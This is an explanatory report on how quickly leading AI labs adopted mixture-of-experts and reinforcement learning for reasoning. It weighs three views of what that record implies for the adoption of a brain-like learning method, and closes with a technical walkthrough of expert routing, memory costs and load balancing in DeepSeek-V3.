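# How quickly frontier labs adopted mixture-of-experts and reinforcement learning for reasoning, and what that says about a brain-like method

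## What was adopted, by whom, and how the time is counted

In the mid-2020s, the leading AI companies adopted two changes to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. One was mixture-of-experts, a design in which each piece of text passes through only part of the network. The other was reinforcement learning for reasoning, which trains a model to work through a problem before it answers. Some AI forecasters expect a quite different method, closer to the way a brain learns, to overtake language models one day. The speed of the two changes matters to them because these are among the few recent cases that show how large companies behave once a new method works.

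### Language models and the two changes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the sequence and starts again. The network is nearly always a transformer, a design that researchers at Google published in 2017. It consists of many similar layers, one after another. Each layer has an attention part, which brings information from earlier tokens into each token, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token on its own. The network's adjustable numbers, called parameters, determine what it does with the text, and a large model has many billions of them.

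Pretraining sets most of these numbers. The network predicts each next token in an enormous quantity of text, and a procedure called gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the parameters slightly to make the real text more probable. Reinforcement learning usually comes afterwards and needs no text to imitate. The model produces an output, receives a score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

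A dense model uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the feed-forward part of some or all layers with many parallel sub-networks, called experts. A small learned layer, the router, picks a few experts for each token. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) describes this as decoupling a model's total parameters from its active parameters, which are those it uses for a given token.

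According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), Mixtral 8x7B, from the French company Mistral, has 47 billion parameters but uses 13 billion per token, so it needs about as much computation as a dense model with 13 billion. It still needs enough memory to hold all 47 billion. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, one of the models that *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) examines, has 30.5 billion parameters and uses 3.3 billion per token, because its router picks 8 of 128 experts in each layer. Both count as mixture-of-experts models, although Mixtral uses a little over a quarter of its parameters for each token and the Qwen model about a ninth.

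Reinforcement learning for reasoning trains a language model by rewarding correct final answers. The model makes many complete attempts at a problem, called rollouts, and a mechanical check scores each one, for instance by comparing the answer with a known solution or by running a program's tests. A reward based on such a check rather than on human judgement is called a verifiable reward. Nobody has to write out the intermediate steps, because the model learns to produce steps that lead to more correct answers. Labs had already used reinforcement learning on chatbots for some years, with rewards based on which replies human raters preferred. That older practice does not count as adoption here, because including it would make the dates several years too early.

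### What would count as brain-like

To train transformers and serve them to customers, the labs have collected data, written software and bought very large numbers of chips. The transformer stack means the network together with this data, software and chips. Having the stack gives labs a reason to keep using transformers. *SpikingBrain2.0* (Pan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the standard transformer's dominance among open models largely to its mature ecosystem and stable training.

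A brain-like method is a learning algorithm modelled on how the brain learns, not a modified language model. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, uses "brain-like" in a similar sense. His *What's the problem & Why work on it now?* (revised in 2024) describes future AI code that would use ingredients similar to those of human intelligence and succeed "for the same underlying reasons". The code would not have to copy details such as spiking neurons. It would resemble the brain in how it learns, which he thinks is by a variation on model-based reinforcement learning, where a learner builds a model of the world and plans with it. He writes in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* that this variation has not yet been invented.

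The label "brain-inspired" is therefore a poor guide on its own, as SpikingBrain2.0 illustrates. A team led by the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences started with Qwen3-4B, a transformer that Alibaba had already pretrained, replaced its attention parts with ones that need less computation, and trained the result to recover the original's abilities. One version borrows from biology by turning the numbers that pass between layers into sequences of spikes, the brief pulses by which neurons signal, so that a specialised chip could run it with less power. The conversion, including a second version that handles images, took fewer than 7,000 hours of GPU time (a GPU is the type of chip on which most AI training runs). The text model reached, on average, more than 95% of the original's performance on general benchmarks. An earlier model, *SpikingBrain* (2025), also started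 from the parameters of a pretrained transformer.

Pan and colleagues explain that conventional models of spiking neurons are poorly suited to large-scale training on GPUs, so researchers have recently removed much of the biological detail to fit the hardware. That may well be sound engineering, and the team's claims are about efficiency, not a new way of learning. But a lab that adopted SpikingBrain2.0 would keep its data, its chips and nearly all of its training code. The model is brain-like in name only, so its adoption would be very weak evidence of how labs would receive the kind of method Byrnes has in mind.

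### The nine labs

The record covers nine developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. Eight of them appear in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), in which a Stanford University research centre and its partners score AI companies each year on how much they disclose. One part of the index covers basic facts about the model, including its size and architecture. The table shows which model the index assessed for each lab, as listed in Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), and whether the lab scored zero on that part.

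| Lab | Home | Model assessed, December 2025 | No points on model information? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | o3 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | United Kingdom and United States | Gemini 2.5 | Yes |
| Anthropic | United States | Claude 4 | No |
| Meta | United States | Llama 4 | No |
| xAI | United States | Grok 3 | Yes |
| Mistral | France | Mistral Medium 3 | Yes |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek-R1 | No |
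| Alibaba | China | Qwen 3 | No |
| Moonshot | China | Not in the index | Not in the index |

All nine companies build large language models, most of them at very great expense. A start-up that has bet on something else would not be on the list, so the list can show how today's leaders treat a new method but not whether an outsider would adopt it first. Anthropic was founded in 2021, and xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek and Moonshot in 2023. None of those five existed in 2017, so they could not have been slow to take up an idea from that year, and any count of adopters among the nine has to account for that.

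### Three ways to count the time

"How long did it take?" has at least three answers, depending on where the clock starts and stops.

- The invention lag runs from the first publication of a method to its first use in a lab's flagship model, the most capable general model that the lab offers at the time.
- The copying lag runs from the first public proof that the method works at scale to the first release by a rival.
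- The spread lag runs from that same proof until five of the nine labs have released a model that uses the method.

The three lags can differ widely, as an invented example shows. A university group publishes a method in January of year 1. Little happens until January of year 7, when one of the nine labs builds the method into its flagship model and publishes results showing that it works at scale. A rival follows in May, and by January of year 9 five labs have released models that use it. The invention lag is six years, the copying lag is four months and the spread lag is two years. Someone could cite the six years to argue that the industry is slow, or the four months to argue that it quickly adopts whatever works, and both figures would be correct.

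The copying and spread lags also depend on what counts as proof. Suppose a research institute outside the nine had trained a large model with the method and published the results in January of year 5, without offering the model to anyone. If that counts as the proof, the flagship of year 7 becomes the first rival's release. The copying lag then grows from four months to two years and the spread lag from two years to four, although nobody has acted differently. Real histories include events like this that could count as the proof, so a lag means little unless it is reported with the event it is measured from.

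For a forecast about brain-like methods, a long invention lag is only weak evidence that labs ignore good ideas, because it includes years when the method may not have worked yet or chips could not run it at an acceptable cost. The copying lag is closer to what a forecaster wants to know, which is how long a lab can expect to be the only one with a new method after showing it. But it describes only the quickest rival, which may have already been working on the same idea for a year rather than copying it. The spread lag better describes the typical lab, but only four of the nine labs existed before 2021, so for any earlier proof the count could not reach five until new companies were founded.

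### How far the dates can be trusted

A release date is the day outsiders can first use a model, but the lab has normally had it for longer. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its public release, and cites statements from Anthropic and OpenAI indicating that staff also used Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 before release. Anthropic has said that another model, Mythos, was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development". Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) quote this remark in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* as an example of how general such disclosures are.

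OpenAI spent at least part of its six months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration, according to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). A lag that ends with a release therefore includes testing and commercial timing as well as the time needed to make the method work. The copying lag starts, by definition, with a public proof, so its start date is firm, but a rival may have the method running months before its release. Measured copying lags will therefore tend to overstate how long a lab needs to get the method working.

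The gap could widen, judging by the same study's interviews with AI researchers. Of the 20 who clearly addressed the question, half expected labs to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, while a fifth expected public release. These are the opinions of a small group, but if the first half are right, an important method might be in heavy use for some time with no release date to record.

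Release dates can also differ by country. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, which draws on 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, notes that these companies have sometimes released models late in Europe or not at all. The dates below are for the first public release anywhere.

Architecture is harder to establish than timing, because closed labs seldom publish it. When a lab releases a model's weights (its parameters) for download, anyone can count the experts. When it only sells access, outsiders depend on what the company discloses, and companies are disclosing less. The average score in Stanford CRFM's transparency index fell by 17 points in 2025, to 41 out of 100, and Mistral's fell by 37. Mistral's Mixtral is a standard example of mixture-of-experts, yet the company scored zero on model information for Mistral Medium 3, so good evidence about one of a lab's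 models can't be assumed to apply to its next.

Unlike mixture-of-experts, reinforcement learning for reasoning adds no layer to the network that would reveal its use, even when the weights are open. Long chains of reasoning in a model's output aren't proof either, because the model may have learned to produce them by imitating another model that was trained this way. It is therefore hard to confirm that a lab used the method without the lab's own account.

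Each date therefore carries one of three grades. *Confirmed* means the lab itself has disclosed using the method, in a paper, a model card, an announcement or the published weights. *Reported* means the claim comes from others, such as journalists, analysts or former employees. *Unknown* means there is neither a disclosure nor a report, though the lab may still have used the method. If a closed lab adopted a method and never mentioned it, the true fifth adopter may have come earlier than the fifth confirmed one, so a spread lag based only on confirmed dates is an upper limit.

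These dates are good enough to estimate roughly how fast the nine labs adopted the two changes. It is less clear whether that speed predicts how they would treat a brain-like method. Mixture-of-experts kept gradient descent and next-token pretraining, and reinforcement learning for reasoning gave a pretrained transformer a new source of reward. A brain-like method would replace the learning algorithm itself.

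## Three views of what the record shows

People can draw at least three lessons from the spread of mixture-of-experts and reinforcement learning for reasoning. One is that labs adopt whatever works within months and would do the same with a brain-like method. Another is that these two changes were unusually easy to adopt because they kept the transformer stack, so they are a poor guide to a method that would replace it. A third is that the history is a fair guide but delay is still likely, because labs copy quickly but seldom take the first risk.

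This report reconstructs all three views from premises that individual writers hold, usually while arguing about something else. None of those writers combines the premises into a forecast about brain-like methods from these two cases.

### Labs would switch within months

The main premise comes from the blogger Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). He is answering people who think human-level AI must be far off because language models can't get there and someone would first have to invent a new paradigm. He grants for the sake of argument that a new paradigm is needed, but argues that neither the wait for its invention nor the time to put it to full use has to be long.

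Alexander estimates the wait using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted t years will probably last about t more. In its usual mathematical form, the chance of lasting at least another x years is t/(t + x). The transformer is nine years old, so the formula gives a 50% chance that something equally important replaces it within nine years and a 25% chance within three. For an advance as large as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the corresponding periods are sixteen years and about five. These estimates are based only on the ages of two inventions, so they are a loose guide at best. Alexander treats them as upper bounds on the wait because many more people now work on AI.

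Alexander's argument about putting the invention to use matters more here. He says that labs spent most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT scaling up, and "we've already scaled up". If someone invented a new paradigm in 2030, any leading lab willing to bet on it could quickly give it enough computing power to train a network the size of a human brain. He expects labs to become willing once language models stop improving with scale. There would be "a few months of confusion" while they tried the proposals they already had, and then scaling would resume where it had stopped.

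Alexander gives no precedent for his figure of a few months. The best support for it comes from *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. The essay examines whether companies with a tenth of the leaders' computing power can keep up, and one way they might do so is by copying. It describes "four minute mile" effects, in which one lab's breakthrough convinces the others that they can do it too, so they work hard to reproduce it.

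Its most detailed example is AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Within seven months of its release, a small academic team had built a similar but less accurate system called RoseTTAFold. The team knew only the broad outline of AlphaFold 2's design, because DeepMind didn't publish the exact architecture and training methods until the day RoseTTAFold came out. On a standard set of test proteins, RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% against 90.2% for AlphaFold 2, according to figures that Epoch's author read off a graph. RoseTTAFold used roughly half as much training compute.

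After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several labs released their own within months, according to Epoch AI, sometimes with several times less training compute. The author has also heard a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the method about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1. If it is true, testing and commercial timing can account for most of even a few months' delay in copying a method.

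Copying is easier when labs keep few secrets, and Buck Shlegeris, a well-connected outsider, thinks they keep few. In *How useful is the information you get*, an essay for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, he guesses that working inside a leading lab would tell him about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future. He notes that models with public weights are not far behind closed ones, but that they were probably trained partly on closed models' outputs, which makes the gap in technique look smaller than it is. His estimate is an average over many kinds of information, and the most relevant single secret lasted longer, since by his count OpenAI kept o1 secret for ten months.

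#### What 809 models show about shared technique

A more systematic test of how much labs keep to themselves comes from a group at MIT. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. For each one they found its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and estimated its training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Then they fitted an equation of this form:

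log-odds of a correct answer = constant + b × log(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The period effect, which the group calls shared algorithmic progress, measures how much better models became across the industry at a given amount of compute. The developer effect, or "secret sauce", measures how much better one company's models are than those of small developers with the same compute and release period. The remainder is specific to each model.

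Because compute is in the same equation, the group can convert each period's effect into an equivalent increase in compute. Using ten times as much compute raises the log-odds by b, which was 0.789. The effect for the last period, from mid-2024 to early 2025, was 0.692. Dividing 0.692 by 0.789 gives 0.88, and 10 to the power of 0.88 is about 7.5. A developer in the first period, which ended in autumn 2023, would therefore have needed about 7.5 times as much compute to match the performance of a developer in the last period.

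That shared gain is substantial, but the differences between companies were sometimes larger. Mertens and colleagues put DeepSeek's advantage over small developers at 2.3-fold and Microsoft's at about 60-fold. Even within one company, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency was 41 times more compute-efficient than one at the 10th. At the frontier, however, the group attributes 80–90% of performance to scale. Compute grew about 5,000-fold between Llama 2 70B, the top model of the first period, and GPT-4.5, the top model of the last.

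The result at the frontier gives some support to the view that labs would switch quickly. If compute mostly decides who leads, a rival with enough of it is unlikely to stay shut out for lack of a technique. But Mertens and colleagues also conclude that technique may spread more slowly than people often assume, because a meaningful part of it is proprietary.

Neither reading should carry much weight. The equation contains no information about when any company adopted any method, so a technique that everyone copied within a month would look the same as one that six companies invented separately. The estimates also put all of the shared gain between the first and second periods and none in the third. Steady copying would look different, though the margins of error are wide. For OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the estimated advantage over small developers is only slightly larger than its standard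 error, so the study can't establish how much secret technique those three have. The group also left out ten reasoning models, including o1, because its compute figures don't cover the computation a model does while it reasons. The main analysis therefore leaves out reinforcement learning for reasoning, one of the two changes at issue.

#### What exactly has been scaled up

The most serious problem for the fast view is that "we've already scaled up" is ambiguous. Labs have the chips, but their trained models, curated data and the software they spent years tuning are all for transformers. In the comments on Alexander's essay, an Astral Codex Ten reader, drawing on Byrnes, objected that a system that keeps learning from experience has to be trained that way from the start. If so, the labs' existing models would not help as a starting point. Another reader replied that labs would find such a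 system much more attractive if scaling began to peter out. That is probably true, but it would not reduce the work needed to build one.

According to Epoch AI, even a lab that knew how to rebuild a rival's method as soon as the breakthrough became public would need a new training run of perhaps three months. Before that, it has to find out what works, and most of the money goes to this step. Even MiniMax and Zhipu AI, Chinese companies that are well placed to copy others, use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs.

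Alexander has an answer in another part of his essay. He expects human-level AI to use deep learning, which he considers a reasonable way to emulate the brain's learning algorithms on computer hardware. If he is right, a lab's experience training large networks would carry over, and a switch within months is believable. If a brain-like method needed its own software and years of tuning, the five years from the transformer to ChatGPT would be the better precedent, even for a lab with all the chips it needed.

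### Both changes left the transformer stack standing

The case against using the record as a guide starts from the claim that an idea's success depends heavily on the hardware and software available when it appears. Hooker (2020) argues this from the history of computing in *The Hardware Lottery*. An idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the existing hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. She worries that an idea can also fail because it doesn't suit them, and that researchers will then take the failure as proof that the idea was bad.

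Hooker's main example is neural networks. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms decades before the field took them seriously. Backpropagation, which works out how to change each parameter to reduce an error, dates from 1963 by her account, and others reinvented it in 1976 and 1988. But the ordinary processors of the time were bad at multiplying large matrices, a core operation in neural networks, so training a network with many layers on them was impractical. GPUs were designed for graphics and video games but happened to be good at this multiplication. Researchers began using them for neural networks in the 2000s, four decades after the first paper on backpropagation. Hooker illustrates the difference with a 2012 Google project that used 16,000 processor cores to recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

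Software can play the same role. Until the mid-1990s, AI researchers mostly worked in LISP and Prolog, programming languages that suited systems built from logical rules but made neural networks cumbersome to write. Hooker thinks rule-based AI stayed popular for so long partly because it suited these languages.

Since then, companies have increasingly designed chips around the operations that neural networks use most, which makes mainstream research cheaper and everything else relatively more expensive. Hooker's example is the capsule network, an image-recognition design meant to handle rotated objects better. Its unusual operations run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs and on Google's own AI chips, called TPUs. *Beyond Moore's Law*, a 2025 paper, similarly warns that hardware optimised for transformers could lead the field to neglect text diffusion, an alternative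 way of generating text, even if it would turn out better in the long run.

Existing hardware favoured mixture-of-experts and reinforcement learning for reasoning, because both run on the GPUs that labs already own. A brain-like method might not run well on them. Hooker points out that deep networks learn through global updates, in which one overall error signal adjusts parameters throughout the network, whereas the brain relies on decentralised local updates. If a method needed a new chip to make local updates well, she estimates that the chip would take two to three years and $30–80 million to develop. Companies whose data centres will soon cost tens of billions of dollars each could easily afford that, but the development time alone would lengthen the copying lag from months to years.

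According to Hooker, a chip pays for itself only if people use it for more than three years, so manufacturers want evidence of lasting demand before they commit. That evidence would be hard to get for a method that runs badly on existing chips.

#### Narrowing in people and money

Two prominent researchers describe a similar lock-in among people. Llion Jones co-wrote the 2017 transformer paper and is now chief technology officer of Sakana AI in Tokyo. At a conference in October 2025, VentureBeat reported, he said that the influx of money and talent into AI had narrowed the research. He said that investors want returns and researchers have to assume three or four other groups are working on the same idea, so they rush out safe papers. Jones compared this with the period just before the transformer, when researchers were making small improvements to recurrent neural networks, the previous standard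 design, and much of that work soon became irrelevant.

Yann LeCun, who left Meta in late 2025 after twelve years, is harsher. According to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, he argued at the VivaTech fair in Paris that every lab poaches the same engineers and chases the same benchmarks, so none can risk deviating. He had said earlier that anyone who wanted to do a different kind of research had to leave Silicon Valley (Fortune, 2025).

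Jones and LeCun each run or helped to found companies that are betting on alternatives, so they have an interest in describing the mainstream as stuck. They are also less hostile to current methods than the headlines suggest. Jones told MUFG, a Japanese banking group, that he had not become "anti-Transformer" and that the research still had enormous value. LeCun calls language models useful and in some tasks superhuman. Investors do fund alternatives. LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, raised over $1 billion to build systems that learn how the world works from video and other sensory data, according to Brown University (2026). François Chollet's lab Ndea is also pursuing an alternative. Chollet favours combining deep learning with a search for short programs, according to The Decoder.

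LeCun does not seem to think the lock-in will last, either. In French Tech Journal's *Yann LeCun on What Comes After LLMs*, he predicts that the industry will recognise the paradigm shift by early 2027. He would be unlikely to expect this so soon if he believed that labs could not change course.

#### Would a misfit ever get as far as a proof?

Hooker's history has a selection problem because it includes good ideas that lacked the right hardware and later succeeded, but not bad ideas that would have failed on any hardware. She acknowledges that nobody can rerun the past with different chips. Capsule networks, for example, may not be very good whatever the hardware.

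A second objection is more damaging because it uses her own argument. Whoever invents a brain-like method will almost certainly develop it on GPUs, since those are the machines researchers can get. A method that runs badly on them will probably never produce an impressive result. So by the time labs have a public proof to copy, the method probably already runs well on GPUs, and labs could adopt it on their existing machines. On this account, the hardware lottery lengthens the invention lag but has little effect on the copying lag.

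The defender's best reply is that a method can fit existing chips and software well enough to be shown to work, but not well enough to be scaled. A research group might demonstrate remarkable learning in a small system, slowly and at great expense per unit, and convince everyone that the idea works. A lab that wanted to make the system a hundred times larger and sell it to millions of people would still need better chips or very different software, and would have to decide what to do with its existing business in the meantime. None of these problems arose when the labs' rivals showed that a transformer could learn to reason.

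The hardware argument therefore limits the record's usefulness but doesn't eliminate it. The speed at which labs adopted mixture-of-experts and reinforcement learning for reasoning is decent evidence about how quickly they would adopt a brain-like method that runs well on GPUs, but poor evidence about one that doesn't. Nobody yet knows which kind a working method would be.

### Labs wait for someone else's proof

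In a concession that points away from his essay's conclusion, Alexander writes that language models still improve with scale. As long as this continues, he says, new paradigms won't be necessary and "frontier labs won't risk pursuing them". The few months of confusion he predicts would begin only after that improvement stalls. By his reasoning, anyone who expects language models to keep improving for years should also expect the labs to leave a brain-like method alone for years.

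Epoch AI suggests one reason for this caution. When a company's training runs are many times larger, a risky run that fails costs many times more, so the leaders may stick to recipes they trust. Companies with less compute have more reason to try a method that could save a lot of it.

The size of a training run doesn't by itself explain why a larger company would be more careful about new methods. Suppose a method has a one-in-five chance of halving the cost of a run and otherwise wastes the whole run. On a $10 million run, the expected saving is $1 million and the expected loss is $8 million. On a $1 billion run, both figures are a hundred times larger, so the gamble is equally bad in proportion. The larger company would have to care about something that grows faster than the cost of the run, such as how far it would fall behind a rival while repeating the run.

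Either company would do better to try the method on a small model first, and a rich lab can afford many more such trials. But small trials can mislead. Epoch notes that some innovations, including the transformer, bring larger efficiency gains as training compute grows. A brain-like method with that property might look mediocre in every small trial, and a lab would learn its real value only by risking the money on a large training run or by watching another lab do so.

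Exploratory research can lose out even when a company's leaders support it, as happened at Meta. Mark Zuckerberg and the company's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, backed LeCun's research on learning from sensory data, according to French Tech Journal. Then in 2025 Zuckerberg set up a new lab to bridge the research division and the group that built Meta's language models, and the research division got drawn into short-term goals. This is LeCun's account, and he left partly because of these events. It still fits Jones's remark that the transformer is so powerful and flexible that it "stopped us from looking for better".

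People who hold the cautious view accept nearly all of the evidence for quick copying, but they disagree with Alexander about what triggers it. He expects a stall in language models to send the labs looking for alternatives, and assumes that one of the existing proposals will be workable. On the cautious view, a stall without a proof would leave the labs with many untested ideas and no good way to choose between them. A convincing proof from outside could start the copying even if language models were still improving, so a newcomer such as AMI Labs matters more than the intentions of the nine.

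Rich, leading labs evidently do not always wait for others to go first, which is a problem for this view. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI and Google developed modern transformer language models, scaling laws (the formulas that predict how performance grows with compute) and reasoning models. When OpenAI started on o1, no rival had publicly shown that reasoning would work.

The cautious view is a claim about the typical lab, so it is consistent with one bold lab that the others followed. Reinforcement learning for reasoning was also a fairly low-risk bet. OpenAI could start from a language model it already had, and it would still have had that model if the experiment had failed. A lab that tried a brain-like method would probably have no such starting point, and it would have to keep paying for the language models that bring in its revenue. The precedent shows that a leading lab will gamble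 on an extension of what it already sells, but neither mixture-of-experts nor reasoning tested whether it would gamble on a replacement.

### Four points in dispute

Much of the disagreement comes down to four points, on which evidence could move someone from one view to another.

- **How long each spread took.** The fast view needs copying lags of months in both cases. If one of them took years, its defenders would have to explain why a brain-like method would resemble the other. A long invention lag followed by a short copying lag would suit the cautious view best, provided the delay came from labs holding back and not from a method that didn't work yet.
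- **How much the labs rebuilt.** It is easy to say that both changes left the stack standing, but labs may have had to rewrite a good deal of their training and serving software. The more they rebuilt, and the faster they did it, the less a brain-like method's demands should count against a quick switch.
- **Whether fit caused the speed.** Both changes suited the transformer, and both also promised large gains at a time of fierce competition. Two cases that share all of these features can't show which one mattered. It would help to find a change that fitted well and spread slowly, or one that fitted badly and spread fast.
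- **What a brain-like method would keep.** If it ran on GPUs and learned by gradient descent, as Alexander expects, labs could reuse most of what they have. If it learned through local updates and never stopped learning, they could reuse much less. Until someone invents the method, any answer is partly a guess.

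## How mixture-of-experts works and what labs had to rebuild for it

Mixture-of-experts changes only the feed-forward part of a transformer's layers. It saves computation but needs a lot of memory and creates heavy traffic between machines, so labs mostly had to rebuild the software that spreads a model over many chips. DeepSeek-V3 is a good example because DeepSeek published its weights, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the engineering in detail.

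### One token's path through a layer

Inside the network a token is a list of numbers, 7,168 of them in DeepSeek-V3. When the list leaves the attention part of a layer, the router multiplies it by a small learned matrix to get one raw score per expert. Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, give the standard formulas for what follows:

pᵢ = exp(hᵢ) / [exp(h₁) + exp(h₂) + … + exp(h_N)]

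y = sum of pᵢ × Eᵢ(x) over the k experts with the highest pᵢ

- x is the token's list of numbers as it enters the experts, and y is the combined result.
- N is the number of experts in the layer, and k is the number that each token uses.
- hᵢ is the router's raw score for expert i, and pᵢ is that score converted to a share between 0 and 1, so that the shares of all N experts add up to 1.
- Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, which is itself a small feed-forward network.

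Suppose a layer has four experts and the router gives them raw scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1. The first formula turns these into shares of 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. If k is 2, only the first two experts run for this token, and the result is 0.64 times the first one's output plus 0.24 times the second one's. The layer then adds this result to the original x and passes the sum on.

Choosing the top k is all-or-nothing, so gradient descent can't adjust it directly. But the share pᵢ also multiplies the expert's output. If that output improved the prediction, training can raise pᵢ, which makes the router more likely to choose the same expert for similar tokens. Researchers had conjectured in 2017 that a router could learn only if it compared at least two experts per token, but Fedus and colleagues found that one was enough.

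In each of these layers, DeepSeek-V3 uses eight of 256 experts per token, plus a shared expert that processes every token. Its router scores each of the 256 separately between 0 and 1, then rescales the eight chosen scores to add up to 1. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a successor with a different scoring function. In the successor's first few layers, a fixed rule, rather than a learned one, chooses the experts according to which token it is.

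### Why computation falls but memory does not

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. The layer-by-layer count in *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) shows that the gap comes from the experts. Each expert consists of three matrices of 7,168 by 2,048 numbers, or about 44 million parameters. The 257 experts in a layer hold 11.3 billion parameters, compared with 0.19 billion in the layer's attention part. All but the first three of the model's 61 layers use experts, so experts account for almost 98% of its parameters.

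In each expert layer, a token passes through nine experts, which together have 396 million parameters. The ordinary feed-forward part of each of the first three layers has exactly as many. An expert layer therefore takes about as much arithmetic per token as a dense layer. The other 248 experts take up memory but do no computation for that token.

The table compares DeepSeek-V3 with two hypothetical dense models, one with as many parameters as DeepSeek-V3 has in total and one with as many as it uses for each token. It uses Mertens and colleagues' estimate of six training operations per parameter per token, but counts only the parameters in use.

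| | DeepSeek-V3 | Dense, 671 billion | Dense, 37 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters used per token | 37 billion | 671 billion | 37 billion |
| Training operations per token | 222 billion | 4,026 billion | 222 billion |
| Memory for weights at 16 bits each | 1,342 GB | 1,342 GB | 74 GB |
| Memory for weights at 8 bits each | 671 GB | 671 GB | 37 GB |

DeepSeek-V3 needs as much memory as a dense model of the same total size, but only about an eighteenth of the computation. A dense model of the same active size would need the same computation as DeepSeek-V3 and about an eighteenth of the memory.

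Memory use doesn't fall, because the next token will probably need different experts. If the router chose experts evenly and independently for each token, a given expert would have a (31/32)¹⁰⁰, or about 4%, chance of going unused by 100 tokens. A batch of a few hundred tokens would use practically every expert in the layer, so all of them have to stay in memory.

How much computation mixture-of-experts saves in practice depends on the dense model it is compared with. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), written by DeepSeek engineers, puts DeepSeek-V3's training at about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 394 billion for a dense Qwen model with 72 billion parameters and 2,448 billion for a dense Llama model with 405 billion. The engineers write that their model matches or beats dense ones with an order of magnitude less computation. That is right for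 the Llama model, but the saving over the Qwen model is only a little more than a third. The three models also learned from different data, so not all of the difference in quality comes from the architecture.

*Switch Transformers* gives a cleaner comparison, using the same data and hardware. A mixture-of-experts model reached a set level of quality in 63 hours, while a dense model that did over three times as much computation per passage took 131 hours. The extra parameters evidently helped even though the model used few of them for each token.

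Storing the weights takes a lot of hardware. An H100, Nvidia's standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has 80 GB of memory, so just holding DeepSeek-V3's weights at 16 bits would take 17 of them. vLLM's *DeepSeek V3*, a guide from an open-source project that makes software for running models, lists eight of the later H200 chips for the 8-bit version, or four of the even newer B200 chips for a version compressed to 4 bits.

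Training needs much more memory than that, because it also has to store gradients and intermediate results. In *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core*, Nvidia (2026) calculates that DeepSeek-V3 spread over 256 GPUs would need 199.5 GB on each one without any memory-saving techniques, including 131 GB for intermediate results. Engineers reduce this by storing some numbers at lower precision, discarding intermediate results that are quick to recalculate, and moving others to CPU memory. Dense training uses these techniques too, but they are harder to do without in mixture-of-experts training.

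### Keeping every expert in use

Without correction, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) describes how the other experts then receive too little training signal to improve, while the overused ones become bottlenecks. The lack of training reinforces itself, because the router is unlikely to choose an expert that has learned little. A lab could end up storing hundreds of billions of parameters that contribute almost nothing.

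The standard remedy is an extra penalty during training. *Switch Transformers* uses a simplified form of an earlier one:

balancing loss = α × N × (f₁P₁ + f₂P₂ + … + f_N P_N)

Here fᵢ is the fraction of tokens in the batch that went to expert i, Pᵢ is the average share that the router gave expert i over the same tokens, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With four balanced experts, every fᵢ and Pᵢ is 0.25 and the penalty is α. If Pᵢ still equals fᵢ for each expert but one expert gets 70% of the tokens and the others get 10% each, the penalty is about 2.1α. It rises to 4α if one expert gets all the tokens.

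The fraction fᵢ measures the real load, but gradient descent can't act on it because it is a count. The share Pᵢ varies smoothly, so training can lower it. The formula multiplies the two so that fᵢ determines how strongly training pushes Pᵢ down, which it does most strongly for the busiest expert.

α is hard to choose. If it is too small, the load stays uneven, and if it is too large, the router spreads tokens evenly even when other experts would process them better. Fedus and colleagues tried values from 0.1 down to 0.00001 and chose 0.01.

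DeepSeek later adopted a method that mostly avoids the penalty. *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) introduced it. The router adds an adjustable number, called a bias, to each expert's score when it picks the top k. After every training step, the software lowers the bias of each overloaded expert by a fixed amount and raises that of each underloaded one by the same amount. In DeepSeek-V3 this amount was 0.001 for most of training. An expert that stayed overloaded for 50 steps would have its bias lowered by 0.05, enough for an expert with a score of 0.58 to be picked over it when its own score is 0.62. The bias affects only which experts are picked. The weight on each picked expert's output still comes from its original score, so the correction doesn't distort the result or add a competing goal to training.

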